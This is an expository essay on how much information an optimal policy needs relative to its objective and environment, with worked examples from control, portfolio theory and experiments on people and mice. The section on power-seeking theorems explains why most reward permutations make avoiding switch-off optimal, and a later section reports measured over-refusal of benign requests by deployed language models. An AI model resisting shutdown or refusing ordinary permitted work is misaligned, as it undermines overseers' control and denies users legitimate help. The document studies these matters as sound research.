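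The objective has some influence on the number of bits, because keeping x in a narrower range takes more information. At a = 2, for example, a fourth correction would narrow the range from ±3 to ±2. But keeping x within any finite range takes at least log₂ a bits, and that minimum depends only on the environment.

### A short rule with millions of pieces

The control examples need more bits per decision as the environment becomes less stable. In other environments each decision takes a single bit, but the table of actions becomes enormous. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary as an endless string of digits after the point. The agent has two actions:

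- Action 0 shifts all digits one place to the left and drops the one that passes the point.
- Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 in the H-th place after the point.

The agent gets one point whenever the first digit is 1 and loses a small amount whenever it uses action 1. Later rewards count for less, and H is roughly the number of steps after which they stop mattering.

The objective and the dynamics both take a few lines to write down. For example, if H is 4 and the state is 0.101101..., action 0 leads to 0.01101..., whose fourth digit is 0. Action 1 adds 1 in that place and gives 0.01111... The new 1 moves one place to the left at each step, and four steps after the action it is the first digit and the agent earns a point. If the fifth digit of the original state had been 1, action 0 would have put a 1 in the fourth place, and action 1 would have turned it into a 0. The optimal policy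 is therefore to take action 1 if digit H + 1 of the state is 0, and action 0 otherwise.

This digit changes very often as the state moves from 0 to 1. The policy switches between the two actions so many times that its graph has 2^(H+1) separate pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and about two million for H = 20. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy that gets at least 92% of the optimal reward still needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A policy with far fewer pieces takes the same action over long stretches of states, and that action is wrong in about half of the states in each stretch.

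The policy information is only 1 bit. If the starting state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its digits are like independent coin tosses, so digit H + 1 is 0 half the time. After each step, a digit that no earlier action has touched moves into that place, so the next decision also uses exactly 1 bit. The policy is also easy to describe, since "look at digit H + 1" is a short rule for any H. But the policy's size grows with H when it is written in a form that lists its pieces or has to build them up. For example, a neural network of fixed depth needs a number of neurons that grows faster than any fixed power of H.

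Dong and colleagues designed this environment deliberately, so they also generated environments at random. The state was again a number between 0 and 1, the reward was the state, and the dynamics for each action were a line graph with at most four pieces. Over a horizon of 10 steps, 8.6% of 1,000 such environments had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When the random generator favoured dynamics with more ups and downs, 68.7% had policies with more than 1,000 pieces. A simple objective and simple dynamics can therefore lead to an intricate policy without careful construction, though how often this happens depends on how the environments are generated.

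### When the right action is hard to compute

The number of pieces is a crude measure of difficulty because it depends on how we graph the policy. A computer that can read digit H + 1 can easily compute the policy above, however many pieces its graph has. Later researchers used a measure from computer science, the size and depth of the circuit of logic gates needed to compute a function.

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) designed an environment whose states contain a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. On its first move, the agent can give up and collect half a point. Otherwise it sets the variables one by one, and gets a full point if the formula is true and nothing if it is false. The agent should therefore continue exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

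The rules and the reward are easy to compute. Feng and Zhong show that a circuit of fixed depth is enough, with a number of gates that grows only as a fixed power of n. Choosing the first move, however, requires deciding whether the formula can be made true, which is NP-complete for formulas of the type they use. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Feng and Zhong extend the construction so that any NP-complete problem can replace the formula.

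The first move is a choice between two actions, so its policy information is at most 1 bit. The policy also has a short description, because a few lines of code can try every combination of values. But with 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. As in chess, neither the policy information nor the description length measures how hard the decision is.

Results of this kind don't always carry over to the policy. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes an environment in which the state is a string of zeros and ones, each action flips two digits, and only the string of all zeros earns a reward. Calculating the expected reward requires knowing whether the number of ones is even, because flipping two digits at a time can never remove an odd number of ones. Small circuits of fixed depth provably can't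 compute this for long strings. But the agent can act optimally without knowing it, by flipping any two ones. If the number of ones is odd, the agent will never reach the reward, so its actions make no difference.

### An upper limit on the length of a policy

Description length ties the policy to the objective and the environment more directly. A planner is a procedure that takes an objective and a model of the environment and works out a policy. Backward induction is one example. Write L for description length:

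L(policy) ≤ L(objective) + L(environment) + L(planner) + c

The inequality holds because we can join the shortest descriptions of the objective, the environment and the planner into one program, with a short added routine that runs the planner on the other two. This program outputs the policy, so the policy's shortest description can't be longer than the program. The constant c is the length of the added routine, which doesn't depend on the problem. The inequality applies to the policy that the planner outputs. When several actions are equally good, other optimal policies can have much longer descriptions, such as one that breaks every tie using a long list of coin tosses.

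General planners are short programs, and the same one works for many problems, so if the optimal policy is much longer than the objective, almost all of the extra length must come from the environment. Take the 1,000 states and 4 actions again, with a reward that marks a single state. Naming that state takes about 10 bits. Under a uniform prior, almost every optimal policy needs about 2,000 bits, so the description of the environment must supply roughly 1,990 of them, minus the lengths of the planner and the routine.

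If the reward is a table of 1,000 random 8-bit numbers, the objective takes 8,000 bits to specify, more than the policy does. The inequality alone would allow the whole policy to come from the objective. The theorem of Harwood and colleagues rules this out for a uniform prior, because their observer knows the reward table from the start and still learns 2,000 bits about the environment from the policy.

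The inequality gives only an upper limit, and the policy can be much shorter than the description of the environment. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state may behave in arbitrarily complicated ways without affecting the reward. An optimal policy can ignore that part.

The objective, the environment and the planner all have short descriptions in chess, the digit-shifting environment and Feng and Zhong's formulas, so the optimal policy does too, as in Chomp. A policy can become enormous only if it avoids running the planner at every decision.

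An agent can also combine planning with stored information. In the digit-shifting environment, it can look k steps ahead and then use a stored function to estimate the value of the states it would reach. Dong and colleagues prove that a stored function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is then enough for optimal play. With H = 20 and k = 10, that is 2,048 pieces, compared with about two million for the policy without planning. An agent that plans by trying every sequence of 10 actions must examine 1,024 sequences at each decision. Each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces needed and doubles the number of sequences to examine.

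The same trade-off appeared when Dong and colleagues trained neural networks in one of their randomly generated environments. The optimal policy has 765 pieces, and the function that gives the value of each action has about 40,000. A network with 16,384 neurons in its hidden layer, trained to estimate those values, did not find a nearly optimal policy even after a million runs through the environment. An agent that planned three steps ahead with a learned model of the environment got close to the optimal reward.

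They found no such limit in more realistic tasks, including simulations of a walking humanoid and of a robot hand turning a cube. After enough training, large networks that chose actions without planning matched the best known results on these tasks. Adding a planner only reduced the amount of experience the networks needed.

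## When does an elaborate objective lead to nearly constant behaviour?

A policy can be much shorter than its objective, just as it can be much shorter than the description of its environment. An objective that fills a book can have an optimal policy that takes the same action in almost every state. An optimal policy reflects only which action is best in each state, and much of the objective may not affect that, or may affect it only in states that rarely occur.

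### Detail that cancels out

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if that number has a million random digits and makes the reward function a million digits longer to write down.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Then, for every move from a state s to a state s′, add this bonus to the reward:

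F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. This method is called potential-based reward shaping, and it is usually used to give a learner hints, for example by assigning higher potentials to rooms nearer the exit.

A short check shows why even random potentials do no harm. Let γ be 0.9, and let rooms A and B have the potentials 57 and 201. Moving from A to B brings a bonus of 0.9 × 201 − 57 = 123.9 points, which looks like a strong reason to go there. But the next bonus, wherever the agent goes from B, contains the term −201, and one step of delay shrinks this to −180.9. That exactly cancels the 0.9 × 201 from the first move. The same thing happens at every later step:

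[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ... = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy that starts in A loses the same 57 points, so their ranking does not change.

The agent that gets a point for each press of button 1 does best by pressing it in every state. If there are 1,000 states and we add bonuses based on a random 8-bit potential for each state, the reward function takes 8,000 more bits to write down, but the optimal policy still uses zero bits.

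An obvious objection is that the new objective is really the old one in a different form. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* supports this objection. Many learning programs keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial estimates come from the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping bonuses. The potentials therefore act like initial guesses, which people don't normally call a goal.

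The objection is right about shaping. The bonuses cancel whatever the transitions between states are, so no change to the building would make the potentials matter. If we measured an objective by its shortest equivalent in this sense, the 8,000 bits would disappear. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can change the optimal policy in some environment. (The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof assumes a sufficiently rich set of transitions, so other additions may be harmless in a particular environment.) So an objective's detail isn't just padding if it would change the best action in some other environment, or already does so in a few states of this one. All the cases below pass this test.

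### An investor who always wants the same portfolio

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty*, studied an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset with a fixed interest rate and a risky one, and who also decides how much to spend. Her objective is the total satisfaction she can expect from her spending over her lifetime. In the case that Merton examined in detail, the best share of wealth to hold in the risky asset is

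(μ − r)/(γσ²)

where μ is the expected return on the risky asset, r is the interest rate and σ² is the variance of the risky return. The symbol γ now stands for the investor's aversion to risk. With an expected return five percentage points above the interest rate, a risk aversion of 2 and a variance of 0.04, which is roughly the historical figure for American shares, the best share is 0.05/(2 × 0.04) = 62.5%.

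The formula does not include the investor's wealth or age, so she should hold 62.5% in the risky asset at 30 and at 80, and after a crash or a boom. If her action is the share she chooses, her policy information is zero.

Merton's objective is fairly short, but we can make it as long as we like. Suppose the investor attaches a different weight to her spending in each of the 600 months of the next fifty years, because of school fees, a sabbatical, a daughter's wedding and so on. At any moment, the best total she can expect has the form

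g(t) × W^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where W is her wealth and t is the time. The weights enter only through g(t), which multiplies the value of every possible portfolio by the same amount, so they can't change which portfolio is best. They do determine how much she spends. The course page *Merton's portfolio problem* gives the optimal spending as wealth divided by a function of time, and the 600 weights shape that function. The detail is real, but it affects a different decision.

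A much shorter addition to the objective affects the portfolio more than the 600 weights did, because it makes the best share in the risky asset depend on the investor's wealth. Suppose she gets satisfaction only from what she spends above a minimum of 10,000 dollars a year, and the interest rate is 2%. She has to set aside 500,000 dollars in the safe asset to guarantee the minimum forever, and she puts 62.5% of the rest in the risky asset. With a million dollars she holds 31% of her wealth in the risky asset, and with two million she holds 47%.

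Whether the best share is constant also depends on the environment. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2024) lists the assumptions behind this result, including a constant interest rate, a risky price that follows a particular kind of random motion, and continuous rebalancing. If interest rates or risks vary over time, the best share can depend on when she plans to spend, and therefore on the 600 weights.

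Whether rebalancing counts as constant behaviour depends on what is treated as the action. Suppose the investor has 100,000 dollars, with 62,500 in the risky asset. If its price rises by 10%, she holds 68,750 dollars of it out of a total of 106,250, or 64.7%, and has to sell about 2,344 dollars' worth to get back to 62.5%. If the price falls by 10%, she has to buy the same amount. Her target share never changes, so recording it gives zero bits per decision. Recording only whether she buys or sells gives 1 bit if rises and falls are equally common, and recording the exact amounts would give more. Similarly, a thermostat's dial can stay at 20 degrees all winter while the heater switches on and off. Any claim that an agent's behaviour is constant therefore has to specify how its actions are described.

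### Fifty clauses that hardly ever apply

Consider the operator of a chemical plant whose instructions are to leave the controls alone except in fifty kinds of emergency. Each emergency calls for its own procedure. Together they account for one decision in a thousand, and all fifty are equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.00002. The policy is deterministic, so its policy information equals the entropy of the actions:

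I(S;A) = 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) + 50 × 0.00002 × log₂(1/0.00002)

≈ 0.0014 + 0.0156 = 0.017 bits

If each procedure takes 2,000 bits to write down, or about 250 characters, all fifty take 100,000 bits. Every clause changes the best action whenever it applies. In an emergency the operator uses 15.6 bits to pick out the right procedure, and the average is small only because emergencies are so rare.

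The number of clauses hardly matters either. Of the 0.017 bits, about 0.011 come from telling emergencies from normal operation, and the other 0.006 from telling the fifty emergencies apart. Doubling the number of clauses while keeping their total probability at 0.001 adds just 0.001 bits. Even a million different emergencies, each with its own procedure, would bring the total to only 0.031 bits. In general, if the exceptions have a total probability of ε and call for N different actions, the policy information can't exceed

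ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) + ε log₂ N

and the length of the clauses doesn't appear in this formula at all.

The total probability of an emergency matters far more. In a training simulator where half of all decisions are emergencies, the same operator following the same instructions uses 3.8 bits per decision. In the real plant, a record of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no emergency, and the policy information estimated from such a record is exactly zero. Seeing every procedure at least once would take about 225,000 decisions on average.

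### Different goals with the same first steps

An agent can also behave uniformly for a long time because the same route leads to most of the places it might want to go. For example, an agent might have to walk down a corridor that takes 999 steps, with an off switch within reach at every step. The far end has 99 buttons, each of which lets the agent into a different room. The agent can't stand still or turn back, and once it switches itself off or enters a room, it stays off or in that room for good.

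Suppose the objective assigns a different number of points per minute to each place and to being switched off, and only the long-run average counts. The agent should end up in whichever of the 100 final states has the most points. If we shuffle the points among the states in every possible way, being switched off is best in 1% of cases. In the other 99%, the agent walks for 999 steps and then presses a button, and its policy information over those 1,000 decisions is 0.011 bits.

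The objective is a table of about 1,100 numbers, but the agent only needs to know which of the 100 final states has the highest number. Identifying that state takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The rest of the table would matter in a building with other exits.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general theorems of this kind. They consider environments with finitely many states, an agent that sees the full state, and rewards that depend only on the state. One theorem compares two actions, a and a′, that are available in the same state. For each action, list all the futures it makes possible, where a future records how often the agent will visit each state, with less weight on later visits. The theorem has two conditions:

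- Swapping some pairs of states turns the list for a′ into part of the list for a.
- The agent can reach the states that lie beyond either action only by taking that action, or an equivalent one, now.

If both hold, then for any reward function and any discount rate, a is optimal under at least as many permutations of the rewards as a′ is. A permutation assigns the same rewards to the states in a different order.

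The proof resembles the swapping argument of Harwood and colleagues, but it swaps the rewards of states instead of the effects of actions. If a′ is strictly better than a under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the paired states gives one under which a is strictly better. Every permutation that favours a′ therefore has a partner that favours a.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have symmetries this exact. Their argument needs less symmetry if only the long-run average reward counts, because they can then ignore the route and compare the states or cycles of states in which the agent could settle. So for any given state, most permutations of any reward function make it optimal to settle somewhere else. Designers often model being switched off as a single state with no way out, so most permutations make it optimal to avoid being switched off. Their example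 is the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game. If we keep the rules of movement but replace the score with some other reward function, staying alive is still usually best, because a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

In these theorems, "most" means only at least half of the permutations. The 99% in the corridor comes from counting the rooms. A count of permutations is also not a probability because, as Turner and colleagues note, people are more likely to specify some reward functions than others, and designers usually try to specify good ones.

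One of Thorstad's three objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do from how it would act on a permuted version of them. In his example, an agent assigns 3 points to being switched off and at most 2 to anything else. It switches itself off, although most ways of reassigning those points would lead it to do something else. The number of such reassignments would matter if a slightly different design or training process could easily have given the agent one of the permuted versions, but Thorstad thinks that is hard to assess.

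Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how one divides the world into states. He replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can move freely but never leave. By the same theorem, most permutations now favour entering Dreamland. In the corridor, a Dreamland of 9,801 states would reverse the odds, and 99% of permutations would send the agent there at the first step. He concludes that either designers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or sophisticated agents would treat all its states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide.

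Thorstad's broader criticism is that the theorems don't establish that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. The corridor example supports a much weaker claim, that one near-constant policy can serve many elaborate objectives. This claim holds even if we have no idea how likely each objective is.

Turner's own view of the work has changed too. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the kind of behaviour people want from an advanced AI. According to a footnote in a revised version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, the paper assumes that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals, which is only sometimes roughly true. Turner later came to regard this assumption as a mistake. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To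 Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli also drop the requirement of optimality and prove similar tendencies for decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter.

### When doing nothing scores best

Some objectives make inaction the best policy by penalising almost everything else. Researchers who want an agent to do its task without damaging its surroundings often subtract a penalty for side effects:

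score = task reward − β × penalty

The number β sets how much side effects count. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures them by how much harder each state of the world is to reach than it would be from a baseline state. One baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. With that baseline, an agent that does nothing has a penalty of zero.

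Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points per delivery, and every way of making a delivery has a penalty of at least 0.2, since parcels leave shelves and floors get scuffed. With β = 10, the penalty subtracts at least 2 points per delivery, so some deliveries may still be worth making. With β above 50, it subtracts more than 10 points, and the robot's best policy is to stay where it is in every state. That policy's required information is zero, even if the penalty uses a catalogue of thousands of objects, each with its own value. The catalogue is still part of a real goal, because with a lower β it would determine which routes the robot takes.

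An agent can be penalised even if it does nothing. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent loses points for changes that people make. A robot in a warehouse where workers take boxes off the shelves might then do best to stop them or put the boxes back, so its actions would again depend on the state. The 2018 paper compares several baselines and recommends using, at each step, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on that step.

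A similar trade-off exists for language models. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents that set out how their models should behave. Suppose that under a document like this, a helpful answer scores 1 point, a refusal scores 0, and an answer loses 10 points for each clause it breaks. Suppose also that the model can't tell which clauses apply, and that answering any given request has a 1% chance of breaking each clause. Each clause lowers the expected score of an answer by 0.1 points. With nine clauses, answering is still better than refusing. With eleven, refusing is better, and with fifty, an answer has an expected score of −4. In this example, adding clauses makes the objective longer and the behaviour more uniform. A model that knew which clauses applied would answer most of the same requests.

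Some deployed systems have been measured refusing almost every request in certain areas. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design for *RefusalBench*. The prompts in each set describe the same task with different proteins: the benign prompt uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use prompt a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. They sent each prompt five times to 19 models available in May 2026, and a panel of three other models classified most of the replies.

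The table gives the rates for five of the models. The last column, calculated from those rates, is the mutual information between a prompt's risk level and whether the model refuses, with the three levels equally frequent.

| Model | Refusals, benign | Refusals, borderline | Refusals, dual-use | Bits per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.10 |
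| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.002 |

Kimi refuses nearly everything and Llama nearly nothing, so their refusals carry almost no information about the risk. Opus 4.6 already refused all dual-use prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign ones, so the newer model's refusals carry less information about the risk. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts, while most other models refused fewer than 7%. The bits in the table are minimum values, because refusals also depend on features of the prompt other than its risk level. They also exclude the content of the answers, which varies by prompt.

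The four Anthropic models in the test refused every dual-use prompt on every attempt. They also refused every borderline prompt in seven of the eight types of task, and 35% in the eighth, which was writing scripts to process biological data. How often they refused benign prompts depended strongly on the task. They refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme, and all 60 requests to make a protein more stable, though these 60 came from only three prompts.

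These refusals may not reflect a long specification, or even the model's own policy. Of the Anthropic models' refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter with a few standard replies rather than a fresh judgement on each request. They tested the whole service that a customer reaches, including any filter in front of the model, and did not test the effect of written specifications.

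Refusals are less uniform on broader sets of harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports results for 21 models on OR-Bench, a large prompt set that includes many harmless prompts that look risky. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts, and this rate was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how often they complied with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B refused one harmless request, to create a website, because the site would feature "debatable content". The audit attributes such refusals to surface cues in the wording. A model that reacts to these cues uses information about the prompt, but not the information it would need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

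## How much information does nearly optimal behaviour need?

The required information of an objective considers only policies that always take a best action. By that standard, the thermostat in a room that is cold one minute in ten needs 0.47 bits per decision. If it never ran the heater, it would use no information and still act correctly 90% of the time. An agent that can accept a small loss may therefore need far fewer bits, although accepting a small loss does not always reduce the information needed, as the digit-shifting environment showed.

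### The trade-off curve

For each level of expected reward V, the trade-off curve gives the fewest bits per decision that will reach it:

I(V) = the smallest I(S;A) among all policies whose expected reward is at least V

The curve runs from zero bits, where the reward is that of the best policy that ignores the state, to the required information, where the reward is the highest possible. Tishby and Polani compare this tradeoff with lossy compression, in which a smaller file means a less faithful copy. *Decision, Inference, and Information* formulates the same problem as finding the least I(S;A) that keeps the expected cost below a limit.

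Consider a single decision, with a fixed probability for each state, and let Q(s,a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The policies along the curve then have the form

π(a|s) = p(a) × exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, p(a) is that action's share of all decisions, as before, and Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in state s add up to one. The agent starts from its habitual mix of actions and shifts it towards those that bring high reward in the current state.

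The number β sets the size of the shift. At β = 0 the agent draws from the same mix in every state and uses no information. As β grows, it concentrates on the best action in each state. At any point on the curve, one more bit buys about 0.69/β points of reward, so an agent that has to pay for its information does best to stop where this rate equals the price. (Wu and Sims use the letter β for the price itself, so their β works the other way round.)

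The formula can't be solved in one step, because p(a) depends on the policy that the formula is supposed to produce. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Choose a value of β and start from any mix p(a) that includes every action.
2. Calculate the policy from the formula.
3. Average that policy over the states to get a new mix p(a).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mix stops changing, then record the reward and the policy information.

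Each value of β gives one point on the curve. Step 2 finds the best policy for the current mix, and step 3 finds the best mix for the current policy, so neither step can worsen the balance of reward and information. For a single decision, the problem also has no false minimum where the algorithm could get stuck.

When an agent makes a series of decisions, its actions affect which states it meets later. Tishby and Polani therefore add a third calculation, of the future reward and future information use from each state. In *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Enami and Kashima (2025) derived exact formulas for steps 2 and 3 in systems like the growing quantity x, with normally distributed disturbances and actions. They prove that the quantity being minimised never rises from one round to the next and so converges, but not that it converges to the lowest possible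 value.

### Two states and two actions

The smallest case is the thermostat in a room that is cold half the time, with one point for each right action. The two states mirror each other, so the best mix is half and half, and the formula makes the agent right with probability q = exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1). Its policy information is

I(S;A) = 1 − q log₂(1/q) − (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))

| Accuracy | β | Bits per decision |
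|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.92 |
| 100% | no finite value | 1 |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% takes 0.19 bits, while raising it from 90% to 100% takes 0.47. The curve gets steeper all the way to perfect accuracy, so allowing the first few errors saves the most bits. Giving up 1% of the reward reduces the bits needed by 8%, and giving up 10% reduces them by 47%.

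At β = 2.20, the trade-off deducts 0.32 points for each bit of information used. The best compromise for this thermostat is then to be right 90% of the time and use 0.53 bits. In the room that is cold one minute in ten, with the same objective and the same penalty, the best compromise is to leave the heater off for good. Starting from an even mix, the algorithm has the heater running in 18% of all minutes after one round, 8.8% after two and 5.6% after three, and the share keeps falling towards zero. The thermostat is again right 90% of the time, but it uses no information.

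There is also a limit on how much reward a few bits can bring. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, proved one for whole episodes, comparing an agent that sees its surroundings with one that has to act on its own predictions. For a single decision, the same argument shows that an agent that draws from its habitual mix without looking at the state loses at most

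0.59 × R × √I(S;A)

where R is the gap between the largest and smallest possible rewards. For the thermostat with 0.19 bits, the limit is 0.26 points. The actual loss is 0.25, because accuracy falls from 75% to 50%.

The factor R matters when mistakes are rare but serious. The operator of the chemical plant uses only 0.017 bits per decision. Suppose a correct routine decision earns one point and a missed emergency loses 1,000. An operator who stopped looking at the instruments would lose about one point per decision on average, which cancels everything the routine work earns. So a nearly constant policy can be far better than a fully constant one.

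### What people and mice do

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman tested whether people follow such a trade-off in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. They recruited 200 people online, showed them one of three images at a time, and let them learn from feedback which of three keys to press.

In one condition, each of the three images had its own correct key, so the required information was log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In another, two of the images also accepted the third image's key, so pressing that key every time would have earned the full reward with zero bits. People earned much more in the second condition, but their policy information fell only slightly. The average change divided by its standard deviation was 0.89 for reward and 0.20 for policy information. This suggests that few people settled on a single key, although they did press the shared key more often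 than the other correct one.

In another test, one image appeared in 60% of trials and the other two in 20% each. When people made a mistake on a rare image, they pressed the frequent image's key more often than the other wrong key. The formula predicts this through p(a), whereas a learner that compared only the values of the keys would choose the two wrong keys equally often. The effect was small (0.25 for one rare image and 0.15 for the other).

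Lai and Gershman also cut the time limit from two seconds to one without changing the rewards. Policy information and the reward people earned both fell by about half a standard deviation. Two of the three images had the same correct key, and with less time people pressed that key more often for the third image, where it was wrong.

In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Shuze Liu and Gershman gave people a task in which they could earn some reward without using any information about the image they saw. Six equally frequent images each had their own best key, and a seventh "safety" key earned a small reward whatever the image. Perfect play required 2.58 bits, while always pressing the safety key required none and earned 0.2 points per trial. The time limit was two seconds, one second or half a second. With less time, people used fewer bits, earned less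 and pressed the safety key more often. Most people stayed fairly close to the best reward possible for the bits they used.

Thirteen participants used little information and earned at most 0.15 points, less than they would have earned by pressing only the safety key. People who had learned the pairs better during training used more bits in the test (correlation 0.79). Low information use in these data can therefore reflect poor learning as well as a sensible response to a deadline.

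The trade-off also describes the behaviour of mice. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (Gershman and Lak, 2025) analyses a task in which a mouse sees a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to report the side. The contrast of the pattern varies, and for blocks of trials one side gives twice as much water as the other. The 2024 preprint covers five mice and 55 sessions. In the median session, reward was within 3.1% of the trade-off curve.

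Being close to the curve doesn't show that an animal is limiting the information it uses. In the two-state case, any agent that is right equally often in both states lies exactly on the curve, whatever causes its errors. Some of the patterns were also faint, and a mouse that can't see one does well to guess the more rewarding side.

The recordings of dopamine neurons are more direct evidence of a penalty on policy information. These neurons respond to rewards, and many neuroscientists think their activity drives learning. Gershman and Lak found that the neurons responded less to the water when the animal's choice departed further from its habitual mix of choices, after controlling for the amount of water and the reward the animal could expect. A penalty would produce this pattern if it acted on the learning signal. The size of the departure was correlated with the amount of water (0.53),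 so the analysis had to separate their effects.

### Agents that pay for information

In a simulation, the price of information is simply a setting. Wu and Sims subtract a charge from the reward at every step:

score = reward − price × log(π(a|s)/p(a))

On average, the logarithm equals the policy information. Agents were trained in two small grid worlds, where they had to reach a goal without falling into a hole or off a cliff. The penalty for using information was varied between 0 and 5, with 50 runs at each value. As the penalty rose, the agents used less information and earned less reward. They still used information mainly where mistakes would lose a lot of reward, such as next to the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff.

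When the penalty on using information is very high, the agent's policy no longer depends on the state. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, note that such an agent may either take the same action in every state or act at random in every state.

Wu and Sims also changed the layout of the grid every 100 episodes, using 20 layouts in all. Agents with a low information penalty lost more reward just after each change but reached a higher reward before the next one. Agents with a high penalty had smoother transitions, partly because they had learned less about the old layout.

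An agent that is penalised for using information can also reduce the penalty by going where it needs less. Suppose a driver loses one point per minute and can choose between two routes. The short one takes 10 minutes and has ten junctions, each with a sign showing the correct turn, which is equally likely to be left or right. A wrong turn would lose too many points to risk, so the driver needs 10 bits. The long route is a straight road that takes 14 minutes and needs no decisions. If the penalty is less than 0.4 points per bit, the short route is better. If it is higher, the driver takes the straight road, and the policy information drops to zero because there are no junctions.

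Eysenbach and colleagues saw the same kind of change in simulated driving, where a limit on information affected what the agents did as well as how precisely they did it. The reward was for driving as fast as possible without a collision. When the agents had to use fewer bits, they overtook fewer cars. In a second version, where they had to stay in their lane, the agents with few bits kept a longer distance from the car in front. Agents used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and those with few bits avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind.

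Their method penalizes the information that enters the agent's internal representation, which differs from I(S;A). The agent predicts its next representation, and only the information missing from that prediction is counted, so the agent can use fewer bits by making its own future predictable. With 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated two-legged walker scored 3,562. A competing method with a memory scored 1,978 at the same bit rate, and methods that compressed each observation separately scored about 530. The reward an agent can get from a given number of bits therefore also depends on what it can remember and predict.

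Saanum and colleagues penalised irregular sequences of actions. One of their agents learned a model that predicted its next action from its previous ones, and the agent received extra reward when the prediction was good. In a walking task, it held some joints in a constant position and switched others between two extremes, pushing itself forward mostly with its left leg. This agent had the highest reward per bit in five of eight simulated control tasks. But in several of the running, hopping and walking tasks, it earned only about 75% as much reward as a second agent, which used an ordinary file-compression program to measure regularity.

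In most of the tasks, that second agent learned faster than agents without a preference for regular sequences, and it often earned more reward in the end. This is consistent with the trade-off curve, which describes the best policy for each number of bits. An agent that is still learning is usually well below the curve, and a preference for regular behaviour can help it find a better policy sooner.

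An agent with the same goal may thus have low policy information because it loses points for using information or because its choices are noisy. A thermostat with a loose wire might follow its sensor half the time and switch at random otherwise. In a room that is cold half the time, it is right in 75% of minutes and uses 0.19 bits. A thermostat with a sound wire that loses 0.63 points for each bit it uses does best with the same policy. Both have the same objective as the thermostat that uses a full bit.

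## What can an observer learn about a goal from behaviour?

The thermostat with the loose wire and the one that incurs a penalty for information behave identically and have the same objective, but identical behaviour can also come from different objectives. This has been a problem from the start for inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) works out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and the set is large.

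### Many rewards for one policy

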